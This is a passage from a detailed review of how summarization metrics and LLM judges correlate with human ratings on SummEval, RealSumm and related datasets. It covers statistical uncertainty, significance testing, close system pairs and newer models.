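| FineSurE, extracted facts | 0.546 | 0.905 |
| FineSurE, human-written facts | 0.677 | 0.949 |

At dataset level, GPT-4 trails ROUGE-1 when it gives a general mark but beats it when it checks facts. This is the strongest support for the idea that GPT-4's performance depends on what it is asked. Its answers on individual facts agreed with the human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, about the same as the crowdworkers' agreement with one another. GPT-4 has an advantage when it checks human-written facts, because the raters used the same list, but it also beats ROUGE-1 when it checks extracted facts.

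The comparison with G-Eval is somewhat unfair because Song and colleagues used G-Eval's coherence score to predict how many facts a summary covers, and a summary can be disjointed but full of facts. In their example, human raters found eight of ten facts in a summary, GPT-4 found seven when it checked them one by one, and G-Eval gave the summary 2 out of 5. Song and colleagues also rewrote G-Eval's prompt to ask about completeness, with and without the list of facts, and report that checking facts one at a time still worked clearly better.

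At system level, the order is reversed, with G-Eval at 0.908 and ROUGE-1 at 0.516. A general mark can evidently rank RealSumm's systems well even if it is a poor guide to single summaries. But the size of G-Eval's lead is doubtful, because Zhang and Bansal found a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.91 for ROUGE-1 on the same dataset. The two ROUGE-1 figures may differ partly because they are different correlation coefficients. The two teams may also have used different versions of ROUGE, and the recall version should suit RealSumm's human score better than F1.

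BARTScore's dataset-level correlation on RealSumm also differs between studies, at 0.199 here and 0.467 in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues. This could be because one team scored summaries against the article and the other against the reference, which should suit RealSumm better. If so, BARTScore would show the same effect as the judge models, in which a metric that ignores the reference does badly on RealSumm.

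The correlation also depends on the model. When Song and colleagues gave other models the human-written facts, the dataset-level correlation was 0.49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT, and 0.75 for Llama 3 70B. These figures exclude answers in an unusable format, which made up a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output and 8 percent of Llama's.

### Judge models since 2023

Judge models from 2025 and 2026 appear to have no published results on RealSumm, so we don't know whether the reversal persists. It was still present at dataset level in 2024, when G-Eval trailed ROUGE-1. If the overlap explanation is right, a stronger model won't necessarily remove the reversal, because getting better at judging general quality doesn't make a model better at judging how closely a summary follows one particular reference. A current model that checks facts individually should do at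 least as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

Researchers still use SummEval often. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which G-Eval with GPT-4 reached a Spearman correlation above 0.5. More recent studies have mostly tested smaller open models. In 2025, Lawrence and colleagues ran G-Eval's prompt on two of them and obtained average sample-level correlations of 0.27 with Mistral 7B and 0.32 with Llama 3 8B. Both are lower than the results for ChatGPT in 2023 and for the fine-tuned BARTScore.

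Another method replaces marks with comparisons. A model writes five summaries of the article, ranging from the worst possible to the best possible. The judge then labels the summary being scored as better than, worse than or similar to each of them. This raised the averages to 0.30 for Mistral 7B and 0.37 for Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the average rose from 0.32 with direct marking to 0.45 with comparisons.

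Comparing summaries also helps on NewsRoom. Lawrence and colleagues report results for PairS, which ranks summaries by asking a judge which of two is better. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, PairS averages 0.67 and G-Eval 0.31. With GPT-4 Turbo, the figures are 0.63 and 0.57. The smaller model thus does slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo when comparing pairs, but much worse when giving scores. The plain BARTScore, at 0.65 in the 2023 test, is about as good as the best of these judges.

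The newest results come from Narayanan and from Haldar and colleagues, both in 2026. Narayanan's 32-billion-parameter judge had an average dataset-level Pearson correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts, compared with 0.45 for ChatGPT's best prompt in 2023. Haldar and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when a judge uses the scale differently from the experts, so their figures can't be compared with correlations. On coherence, consistency and relevance, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. On fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

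The negative values mostly reflect the harsh marking described earlier. In 2023, GPT-4 was too lenient instead. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* reports that it gave full marks for consistency to all 100 summaries from one system, which made the correlation for that system undefined.

A judge model's internal activations may also contain information about a summary's quality that its marks leave out. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before each judge gave a mark, then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' median mark from a few dozen features of those activations. The classifier agreed with the experts better than the judges' own marks did on fluency, where its alpha was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, and in most other cases. Part of the gain must come from calibration, because the classifier learned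 from 1,280 expert ratings that 5 is the usual mark for fluency. The training and test data also share the same articles and systems, so the classifier may have learned to recognize good systems instead of good summaries.

Recent studies use different human standards. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a single statistical model to compare 17 open models with all eight SummEval raters, both experts and crowdworkers. The two groups' ratings are almost uncorrelated, so it is hard to say what quality their combined ratings represent.

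### Had the models seen the ratings?

SummEval's and RealSumm's ratings had been public for about two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could have been in its training data. A judge that had memorized the ratings would get a high correlation without assessing the summaries. Neither Wang and colleagues, nor Gao, Ruan and colleagues, nor Song and colleagues report any evidence that this happened or any test for it.

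Two results make large-scale memorization less likely, though neither rules it out. ChatGPT did badly on RealSumm, whose ratings were just as public as SummEval's. SummEval's data also include ratings from both experts and crowdworkers, but Narayanan's judges agreed only with the experts. A model that had memorized the full records should have shown some agreement with the crowdworkers too. However, some copies of the dataset contain only one average score per summary, and a model could have learned from one of those.

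The CNN/DailyMail articles and their highlights have been online since before 2020, so ChatGPT may also have memorized the reference summaries and used them even when the prompt left them out. But this should have helped it most on RealSumm, where it did worst.

New ratings would provide a better test, as long as the model's training ended before they were published. One possible source is *References Matter* (2025), in which three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents on SummEval's four dimensions. Some of the summaries were written by recent language models. If a judge did well on SummEval but poorly on the new ratings, it might have memorized SummEval's ratings, or the new summaries might be harder for it to rank. Running an older metric such as ROUGE on both datasets would help separate the two explanations, because ROUGE can't memorize ratings.

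## How precise the published correlations are

Each correlation reported so far comes from one set of systems and one set of articles. SummEval has 16 systems and RealSumm has 25, with 100 articles each. The published figure for ROUGE only estimates how well it ranks other systems on other articles, which is what a developer who relies on it wants to know. In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues tested several ways of measuring the uncertainty of this estimate and found that it is large.

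### Sixteen points and a hundred articles

Part of the uncertainty comes from which articles are sampled. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) repeatedly drew two random sets of 100 articles from each dataset and ranked the systems on each set, by human judgment and by metric. The two human rankings agreed at a Kendall's tau of about 0.80 to 0.85, so 8 to 10 percent of system pairs changed order. The metrics' rankings were less stable, with a tau of about 0.6 to 0.8.

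The choice of systems adds more uncertainty. A system-level correlation on SummEval is computed from only 16 points, one per system, no matter how many articles people rate, and a different set of summarizers from the same years would have given different points.

The textbook way to put a range around a correlation is the Fisher transformation. For Kendall's tau and $n$ systems, the 95 percent confidence interval is

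$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\tau) \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{n-4}}\right)$$

In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues reported a system-level tau for ROUGE-1 of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on RealSumm. The formula gives intervals of 0.11 to 0.70 for SummEval and 0.57 to 0.84 for RealSumm.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores. Deutsch and colleagues tested this in 2021 for the system averages of 13 metrics. On SummEval, 11 of the 13 failed a test of normality, though all 13 passed on RealSumm. They therefore used bootstrapping, which doesn't assume normality.

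### Resampling systems, articles or both

Bootstrapping treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population it came from. For a correlation on SummEval, it works like this:

1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16 available, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 100 articles from the 100 in the same way.
3. Build new tables of human and metric scores from the chosen systems and articles.
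4. Calculate the correlation between the new tables and write it down.
5. Repeat many times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is the 95 percent interval.

An average draw contains about 10 different systems and 63 different articles. Skipping either step 1 or step 2 gives two other methods, and each of the three methods produces an interval that applies to a different population.

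| Resampled | Kept fixed | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Systems | These 16 systems on new articles of the same kind |
| Systems | Articles | New systems of the same kind on these 100 articles |
| Both | Nothing | New systems on new articles |

People nearly always use a metric on new systems and new articles, so they need the last row. To see how much the choice matters, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the articles at random into halves. They calculated an interval for the metric QAEval from one half and checked whether it contained the Pearson correlation in the other. QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. The table shows how often the interval contained the correlation in 1,000 splits.

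| Method | SummEval, system-level | RealSumm, system-level | SummEval, sample-level | RealSumm, sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Resample systems | 81% | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Resample articles | 70% | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| Resample both | 98% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

On RealSumm, a nominal 95 percent interval computed by resampling only articles contains the correlation for new systems and articles 68 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent when both systems and articles are resampled. At system level, resampling only articles does worse than resampling only systems, which suggests that the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of articles.

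The 95 percent target that Deutsch and colleagues use seems too high. A confidence interval is supposed to contain the true correlation, but here it had to contain a second estimate with its own random error. If the two halves are equally precise and their errors are normal, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either one. A correct 95 percent interval would then contain the second estimate only about 83 percent of the time. By that standard, resampling articles alone still makes the intervals too narrow, while resampling both makes them somewhat too wide. The Fisher formula performs quite well at system level, despite its dubious assumption.

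### ROUGE-2 on SummEval: −0.09 to 0.84

When both systems and articles are resampled, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau with SummEval's relevance ratings runs from −0.09 to 0.84. The share of system pairs ranked wrongly is $(1-\tau)/2$, which Deutsch and colleagues report as between 9 and 54 percent. (The rounded endpoints give 8 and 54.5 percent.) That is about 10 to 65 of SummEval's 120 pairs. ROUGE-2 could therefore be a good guide to which summarizer people prefer, or slightly worse than chance.

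Deutsch and colleagues point out that values near the ends of the interval are less likely than those near the middle, and the interval is probably a bit too wide for the reason just given. But even the narrower Fisher interval for ROUGE-1 means that the metric and the human judgments disagree on the order of between 15 and 45 percent of system pairs. Scoring the systems with the metric on the whole CNN/DailyMail test set narrows the intervals somewhat. On the 2008 TAC data, with 58 systems, ROUGE-2's interval was 0.49 to 0.74, or disagreement on 13 to 26 percent of pairs.

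Sample-level intervals are much narrower than system-level ones, but they describe a different correlation, so they can't replace a system-level interval for someone choosing between summarizers.

None of these intervals accounts for differences in software or settings. In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues reported a system-level tau of 0.77 between BERTScore and human relevance ratings on SummEval, whereas Fabbri and colleagues had found 0.43 for BERTScore's F1 version. The two teams may have used different references or different language models inside BERTScore. The gap of 0.34 is larger than most of the differences that papers report between metrics.

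### Testing whether one metric beats another

Two metrics' correlations can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Both metrics are compared with the same human ratings of the same summaries, so an unusual set of systems tends to raise or lower the two correlations together. A test of the difference has to account for this.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend the permutation test that Gao and colleagues later used to compare correlation measures. The test swaps two metrics' scores on randomly chosen summaries, which should make no systematic difference if the metrics are interchangeable. Deutsch and colleagues put both metrics on the same scale before swapping. They also describe versions that swap all the scores for a system or an article at once.

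To compare tests, the study needed a pair of metrics in which one was certainly better. It let ROUGE-1 see only a random portion of each summary's words and assumed that this version was worse than the full one. On SummEval, the permutation test that swaps scores for single summaries detected the difference more often than a paired bootstrap or Williams' test at every portion tested. At system level, the other two tests almost never detected it.

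The simulation measured how often a test detects a real difference but not how often it reports a false one, which may make the permutation test look better than it is. Suppose one metric overrates a particular system on all 100 articles. The permutation test swaps the two metrics' scores summary by summary, so each metric gets about half of that error in every shuffle, and the error largely cancels out of the difference between them. The observed difference then looks unusually large and counts as significant, even if it depends on a single system that another dataset wouldn't include. Swapping all of a system's scores together would keep such errors intact. A significant result from the recommended test is therefore better evidence about SummEval's 16 systems than about summarizers in general, although Deutsch and colleagues expect it to hold for both.

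### Why Williams' test found nothing

Williams' test is the usual choice in machine translation, and Bhandari and colleagues used it on RealSumm. It needs only three correlations: each metric's correlation with the human scores, $r_x$ and $r_y$, and the correlation between the two metrics, $r_{xy}$. With $n$ systems, the test statistic is

$$t = (r_x - r_y)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{xy})}{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_x+r_y)^2}{4}(1-r_{xy})^3}}$$

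$$K = 1 - r_x^2 - r_y^2 - r_{xy}^2 + 2\,r_x r_y r_{xy}$$

The quantity $K$ shrinks as the three correlations approach 1, so the same gap produces a larger $t$ between two excellent metrics than between two mediocre ones. Translation metrics are often excellent in this sense. Deutsch and colleagues applied Williams' test to the German-to-English metrics from the 2019 competition, whose system-level correlations averaged 0.9, and found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, about where ROUGE-1 stands on SummEval, only 3 differences remained significant.

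This makes a nonsignificant Williams' test on SummEval very weak evidence that two metrics are equally good, but it doesn't invalidate the significant results on RealSumm, where correlations are often above 0.9.

### Which metrics beat ROUGE

Deutsch and colleagues ran the permutation test on every pair of metrics, using Pearson correlations. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires a smaller p-value as the number of tests grows.

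On TAC 2008 and SummEval, QAEval and BERTScore stood out at system level, and the test found no significant difference between them. At sample level, BERTScore was significantly better than all the other metrics. The results with Spearman and Kendall were mostly the same, except that QAEval lost its advantage over some metrics on TAC 2008, including ROUGE-2. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

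On RealSumm, by contrast, the ROUGE metrics did well, and S3, which combines several features including ROUGE scores, beat most of the other metrics.

### How large a gap the datasets can detect

None of these studies reports the smallest difference between two metrics that SummEval or RealSumm can detect, but Williams' formula gives a rough estimate for system-level Pearson correlations. Suppose two metrics correlate with each other at 0.9, and the weaker one correlates with SummEval's ratings at 0.6. The stronger one would need to correlate with the ratings at about 0.74 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. If the metrics correlated with each other at only 0.7, it would need to reach 0.82. On RealSumm, with 25 systems, the weaker metric at 0.9 and the metrics again correlating with each other at 0.9, about 0.95 would be enough.

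Those gaps are just large enough to reach significance. If the true gap were that size, random error would put the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, so the true gap must be larger to be detected reliably. The permutation test can detect smaller gaps, but the reservation above about new systems applies.

Other evidence also suggests that small differences between metrics are hard to detect. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the average p-value for differences in system-level Kendall correlation was 0.38, when it would have been about 0.5 if no metric had differed from any other. Liu and colleagues collected human scores for 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, five times as many as in SummEval or RealSumm. Using more articles narrowed the metrics' confidence intervals and made similar metrics easier to tell apart, but the intervals were still wide and similar metrics were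 still hard to distinguish. Adding articles also can't make up for having only 12 systems in the data.

### The narrower intervals on RealSumm

The intervals on RealSumm are narrower than those on SummEval and the correlations are higher, but Deutsch and colleagues trust SummEval more. Fabbri and colleagues chose SummEval's articles at random, whereas Bhandari and colleagues used metric scores to spread RealSumm's articles over several levels of difficulty. Deutsch and colleagues think this produced a mix of good and bad summaries that is easier to score than a typical set.

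This explanation is doubtful, because RealSumm's sample should resemble the full test set about as well as SummEval's does. The intervals would differ in width anyway. By the Fisher formula, ROUGE-1's interval is 0.59 wide on SummEval and 0.27 wide on RealSumm. Increasing SummEval's number of systems to RealSumm's 25 would alone narrow its interval to 0.45, while raising its tau to RealSumm's 0.73 would alone narrow it to 0.36. The higher tau therefore accounts for more of the difference than the extra systems do. RealSumm's tau may be higher because its human scores count facts shared with the reference, which is close to what ROUGE measures.

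The narrow intervals understate the true uncertainty because the bootstrap and the Fisher formula both treat RealSumm's 25 systems as independent draws. Some of them are variants of the same system. Variants tend to get similar scores from both people and metrics, so they add less information than new systems would.

### Do recent papers report intervals?

In their 2025 review, Oliva and colleagues note that papers introducing new metrics also differ in the significance tests they use. Significance testing is still uneven in 2026 papers that use SummEval.

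Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a metric that checks for invented names, relations and quantities. Its system-level Spearman correlation with the average of SummEval's four dimensions is 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the next best metric and 0.55 for ROUGE-2. They say they report 95 percent intervals throughout, but the results contain only coefficients and p-values. The p-value of 0.006 for their metric is evidence that its correlation is not zero, but does not test whether it is higher than ROUGE-2's. The Fisher formula for Spearman's coefficient gives an interval of 0.19 to 0.88, which includes the coefficients of all seven lower-ranked metrics.

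The paper uses Williams' test to claim that the full metric is significantly better than any version with a part removed. The closest of these versions has a correlation of 0.62, which is 0.04 below the full metric's. With 16 systems, that difference can be significant only if the two versions' system scores correlate with each other at more than 0.99. A correlation that high is hard to reconcile with the claim that each part adds something distinct.

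*LongSumEval* (2026) reports a tau of 0.683 for its own metric on SummEval's consistency ratings and 0.567 for an older one, QuestEval. The p-value below 0.001 again appears to test only whether the correlation differs from zero. Both figures are multiples of 1/120, as expected from ranking 16 systems, and correspond to 101 and 94 correctly ordered pairs out of 120. The seven-pair difference is well within the uncertainty, since the Fisher interval for 0.683 is 0.43 to 0.84.

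*RubriX* (2026) reports average Spearman correlations on SummEval of 0.541 for a judge model called Jev, 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.483 for RubriX. The G-Eval figure is the one its developers published. A paired test of these differences would require each judge's scores for every summary, not just the published averages.

Some recent papers report confidence intervals. Narayanan gave one for the difference between a judge's correlation with SummEval's experts and its correlation with the crowdworkers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) compares two ways of turning a language model's token probabilities into a rating, and calculates the sample-level correlations of both on the same 10,000 resamples, as a comparison should. It resamples only the articles, so its intervals apply only to SummEval's 16 systems. In the test with QAEval, intervals made by resampling only the articles contained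 the correlation for new systems and articles 73 percent of the time.

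## Systems that are close in quality or newer than the dataset

Researchers usually compare a new summarizer with one that is almost as good, but the systems in SummEval and RealSumm vary widely in quality. Researchers also apply metrics to models that came out years after people rated the summaries in these datasets. For both reasons, a metric's published correlation with human ratings may be a poor guide to how well it works in practice.

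### Why correlation falls in a narrow range

Suppose a metric's average score for a system equals the system's true quality plus an error. If $V$ is the variance of quality across systems and $E$ the variance of the errors, the squared correlation between score and quality is

$$r^2 = \frac{V}{V+E}$$

Keeping only systems of similar quality makes $V$ smaller and leaves $E$ as it was. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its old value, the correlation becomes

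$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

If a metric's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.9 with human judgment falls to 0.72 when the spread in system quality halves, and to 0.46 when it shrinks to a quarter. The correlation falls because the errors are larger relative to the differences between systems. This effect, called range restriction, probably explains much of the drop in correlation on RealSumm when only the best systems are compared.

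Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, had people rate 300 answers to questions about science fiction stories on a scale from 1 to 100. Two systems based on BART wrote 200 of the answers, and their average ratings were 18 and 28. People wrote the other 100, which averaged 91. ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.63 over all 300 answers, but −0.07 over the systems' answers alone and 0.07 over the human answers alone. For BERTScore, the same three correlations were 0.69, 0.06 and 0.01.

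Range restriction should lower a correlation, but here the correlation falls almost to zero. The two metrics' scores may reflect only the difference between human and machine writing, which doesn't help in choosing between two summarization systems.

### Scoring systems on all 11,490 articles

Tests of metrics usually average a metric's scores over only the 100 articles that people rated, which adds error to these correlations that is easy to reduce. Running a metric takes little effort, so researchers already publish a system's average score over all 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues proposed using the full test set for the metric and the 100 articles for the human ratings. They think the older practice is left over from the DUC shared tasks, whose test sets were small enough for people to rate everything.

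Using 115 times as many articles reduces the variance of the metric's average scores by about 99 percent, as expected, and makes its ranking of the systems nearly the same from one random draw of articles to the next.

The confidence intervals for tau shrink by an average of 51 percent on SummEval and 16 percent on RealSumm when the bootstrap resamples articles but keeps the systems fixed. They shrink by 14 and 12 percent when it resamples both, which is the better guide to new systems. After a 14 percent reduction, an interval as wide as ROUGE-2's on SummEval (−0.09 to 0.84) would still span about 0.8. The human ratings still cover 100 articles, and SummEval has 16 systems.

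Running the metric on the whole test set also removes some shared luck. If a system happens to do well on the 100 rated articles, its human and metric averages on those articles both rise, which raises the correlation. Its metric average over the whole test set is hardly affected. The resulting correlation may be lower, but it applies to the scores that researchers publish.

### Half a ROUGE point

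Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 that introduced a summarizer and tested it on CNN/DailyMail, to find out how close competing systems usually are. The two best models in each paper were 0.49 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, with gaps ranging from 0.12 to 1.28. RealSumm's systems, by contrast, fall into groups about 5 points apart.

They then recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. For pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, ROUGE-1's tau was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on RealSumm, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 for all pairs. BERTScore's tau on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

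On SummEval, the half-point limit also selects about a fifth of the pairs, or 24 of 120. If there are no ties, the published values of tau correspond to these counts:

| Metric | Closest 24 pairs | Other 96 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 13 right, 11 wrong | 74 right, 22 wrong |
| BERTScore | 17 right, 7 wrong | 89 right, 7 wrong |

ROUGE-1 ranks 54 percent of its closest pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 77 percent of the others. Half of BERTScore's errors are in the closest fifth of pairs.

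### How much weight the 0.08 can bear

Thirteen correct pairs and eleven incorrect ones are weak evidence for any conclusion. If the 24 pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the share of correct pairs would be about 35 to 72 percent, which corresponds to a tau between −0.30 and 0.44. The upper end is just below ROUGE-1's tau for all pairs. Because the pairs share systems, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

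The human order of similar systems may be wrong too. If a share $e$ of the human orders is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the metric's, then

$$\tau_{\text{observed}} = (1 - 2e)\,\tau_{\text{true}}$$

If the human ratings put a quarter of system pairs in the wrong order, tau is half what it should be. When raters' scores are compared on two random sets of 100 articles, 8 to 10 percent of system pairs change order, or 10 to 12 of SummEval's 120 pairs. Two equally good systems would change order half the time, so 20 to 24 such pairs could account for all of these reversals. If those were also the pairs that ROUGE-1 scores closest together, noise in the ratings could explain the whole drop to 0.08. Such a complete overlap is unlikely because ROUGE-1 and the raters often disagree about which systems are close in quality.

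Collecting more ratings would help distinguish similar systems, but progress would be slow. Liu and colleagues estimated how slow using RoSE, their collection of human scores for recent summarizers. For two systems 1 to 2 points apart in ROUGE-1 recall, they estimated that people would find a significant difference about 20 percent of the time after scoring 100 articles, and about 50 percent of the time after scoring 500. Deutsch and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare similar systems directly, instead of rating systems of every quality separately.

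The choice of pairs raises a different problem, because the metric itself determines which pairs count as close. Any imperfect metric does badly on pairs that it scores almost equally. Suppose that the differences in metric score and in human rating between pairs of systems follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. When the metric scores are $d$ standard deviations apart, the probability that the raters favor the same system is

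$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $d$ approaches 0, the probability approaches one half, however good the metric is. Under the same assumption, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, which allows a comparison between metrics with the overall taus of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore on SummEval:

| Gap in metric score (standard deviations) | Overall tau 0.45 | Overall tau 0.77 |
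|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 | 80% | over 99% |
| 2 | 96% | over 99% |

For the closest 24 pairs, this model predicts that ROUGE-1 will get about 13 right and BERTScore about 15. The actual numbers are 13 and 17, so ROUGE-1 does about as well on close pairs as its overall correlation suggests.

A developer whose new system scores half a point higher needs to know how often a gap of that size matches human judgment. On these data, it does so barely more than half the time. But tau on close pairs is a poor way to compare metrics, because the set of close pairs differs from metric to metric.

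Liu and colleagues used human scores to determine which pairs of systems were close in quality. They sorted the 66 pairs formed by their 12 CNN/DailyMail systems into six groups of 11, according to how much the two systems differed in the share of reference facts their summaries conveyed. ROUGE-1 ordered six of the 11 closest pairs correctly, nine of the 11 in the next group, and all 44 in the other four groups. BERTScore ordered five of the closest pairs correctly and got all 11 right only in the group with the largest differences.

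So metrics do worse on similar systems even when human judgments determine which systems count as similar. Error in the human scores can still contribute, because the order of the closest systems is the least certain even with 500 articles. But ROUGE-1's overall tau in this test was 0.79, although all 12 systems had ROUGE-1 F1 scores between 43.8 and 47.8. A metric can evidently rank systems with fairly close scores when there are many articles and the human score measures the same thing as the metric.

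Deutsch and colleagues conclude from their results that a half-point gain in score may not be real, but that if scores rise steadily over several years, the summaries have probably improved. They compare progress in summarization to stochastic gradient descent, a training method whose individual steps are often wrong although their average direction is right.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

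Peyrard found that metrics disagree about high-scoring summaries, which raised the concern that results from tests on TAC's weak summaries might not apply to better ones. At least some of the metrics must be wrong about the better summaries, but the disagreement doesn't show which. However, metrics disagree just as much within any narrow range of scores, so the cause is probably the narrow range rather than high quality. If so, metrics should still detect large differences between modern summarizers.

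*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial test. Crowdworkers rated summaries from ten large language models, prompted with either an instruction alone or an instruction and five examples. With two older models, Pegasus and BRIO, this gave 18 configurations on CNN/DailyMail. The system-level tau with relevance ratings was 0.72 for ROUGE-L, 0.70 for BERTScore and 0.81 for BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings.

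These high values partly reflect the range of quality. The three versions of GPT-3 scored between 1.84 and 3.50 for relevance when they had neither examples nor instruction tuning (training to follow written requests), while every other configuration scored at least 3.85. These three weak configurations appear in 48 of the 153 pairs. Even if ROUGE-L ordered all 48 correctly, its tau for the remaining pairs would still be about 0.59, so the newness of the models alone didn't make the metric fail.

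However, ROUGE-L consistently gave higher scores to Pegasus and BRIO, which had trained on the dataset's own references, than to language models whose summaries people rated as highly or higher. When two language models differed by more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L, people usually ranked them in the same order. On the scale used in the survey of 23 papers, that difference is 5 points, or ten times the typical ROUGE-1 gap.

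The results were much worse on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, where ROUGE-L's tau with faithfulness to the article was −0.27. The raters judged only 37 percent of XSum's reference summaries faithful, compared with 97 percent of the best language model's summaries. Leaving out a reference's unsupported claims lowers a summary's ROUGE-L score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the references for 50 of the articles with summaries by freelance writers, the correlation became clearly positive.

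Good references may not solve the problem for long. Six people compared the freelancers' summaries with those of the best language model and as a group preferred neither. Individual readers did have preferences, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). If a system writes as well as the author of the reference, there is no obvious reason to lower its score for differing from the reference.

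### The human standard changes the ranking

The choice of human rating also matters more with newer models. In a smaller comparison, Liu and colleagues had people judge GPT-3 and three other models in several ways. The first two columns below are ratings from 1 to 5, and the third is the share of facts in the reference that each summary conveys.

| Model | Coverage of the article | Similarity to the reference | Reference facts |
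|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |

GPT-3 came first when raters compared summaries with the article and last when they compared them with the reference. A metric that correlates strongly with coverage of reference facts would rank GPT-3 last, which would be correct if summaries are judged by how well they match the reference.

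The coverage ratings have weaknesses too. GPT-3 also came first among raters who never saw the article. Four raters' coverage scores agreed better with their own ratings made without the article (0.40) than with other people's coverage scores (0.19). The raters may just have liked GPT-3's style. Length can't fully explain the preference for GPT-3, since its summaries and BART's both averaged 69.5 words.

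On the 12 older systems in RoSE, the best metric also depended on which human ratings were used for comparison. ROUGE-1 matched the similarity ratings but not the coverage ratings. Lite³Pyramid showed the opposite pattern, with a tau of −0.17 for similarity and 0.67 for coverage. Part of that 0.67 may be due to summary length, since the raters tended to favor longer summaries.

RoSE also extends the RealSumm comparison of judge models and word overlap to newer systems. Measured against the share of reference facts that a summary contains, G-Eval with GPT-4 had almost the same system-level tau as ROUGE-1 (0.78 and 0.79), but its sample-level tau was much lower (0.27, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-1).

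### Adding references on SummEval and GUMSum

If a single poor reference is the problem, using several should help. *References Matter* tested this on SummEval, which has 11 references per article, and on GUMSum, which has five human-written summaries for each of 48 documents in 12 genres. On SummEval, each added reference tended to raise the correlation between the metrics' scores for individual summaries and the experts' ratings. On GUMSum, where the correlation was weak or absent to begin with, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered it.

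The GUMSum summaries came from four language models: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Their average ratings were all between 4.07 and 4.82 out of 5, and on each quality dimension the four models were less than half a point apart. The average ratings of the human-written summaries fell within the models' range on all four dimensions. With ratings this close, it would be hard to show a correlation even for a good metric.

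Other differences between the datasets could also explain the result. GUMSum covers many genres and had different raters. Its writers followed strict guidelines, and their summaries of a document resemble one another more than SummEval's references do, so each additional summary adds less information. *SQuALITY* also found no benefit from using more references, though its four references per question were very diverse.

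The same four models also summarized SummEval's 100 articles for the study, but people did not rate these 400 summaries. Rating them under SummEval's original instructions would keep the articles and references the same and change only the systems, so it would test much more directly whether SummEval's correlations hold for newer models.

Additional references also make ROUGE's system rankings more stable, which matters when systems are close in quality. *References Matter* repeatedly ranked the SummEval systems using randomly chosen references. With one reference per article, ROUGE's rankings changed considerably from one draw to the next. The version of ROUGE that takes the best match among several references needed five to ten of them to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. METEOR and BLEURT were also stable with one reference. A small lead on ROUGE may therefore depend on who wrote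 the reference. Of the recent summarization papers the study surveyed, 79 percent used ROUGE.

### Beyond news

SummEval, RealSumm and NewsRoom contain only news, and most newer datasets are not much more varied. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists 15 recent datasets for testing metrics. Seven contain only news, three only dialogue, and two both. The remaining three include documents such as scientific papers and government reports, but their human labels cover only faithfulness. They therefore can't show whether a metric gives higher scores to more coherent or relevant summaries of patents or medical articles.

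A metric that works on news may not transfer to other fields for practical reasons. Some metrics generate questions about names and other entities, then check whether the article and the summary give the same answers. This suits news, which mentions many people and places, but software that finds names may miss the important terms in a specialized field. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ramprasad and colleagues in which metrics based on question answering or textual inference had Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts.

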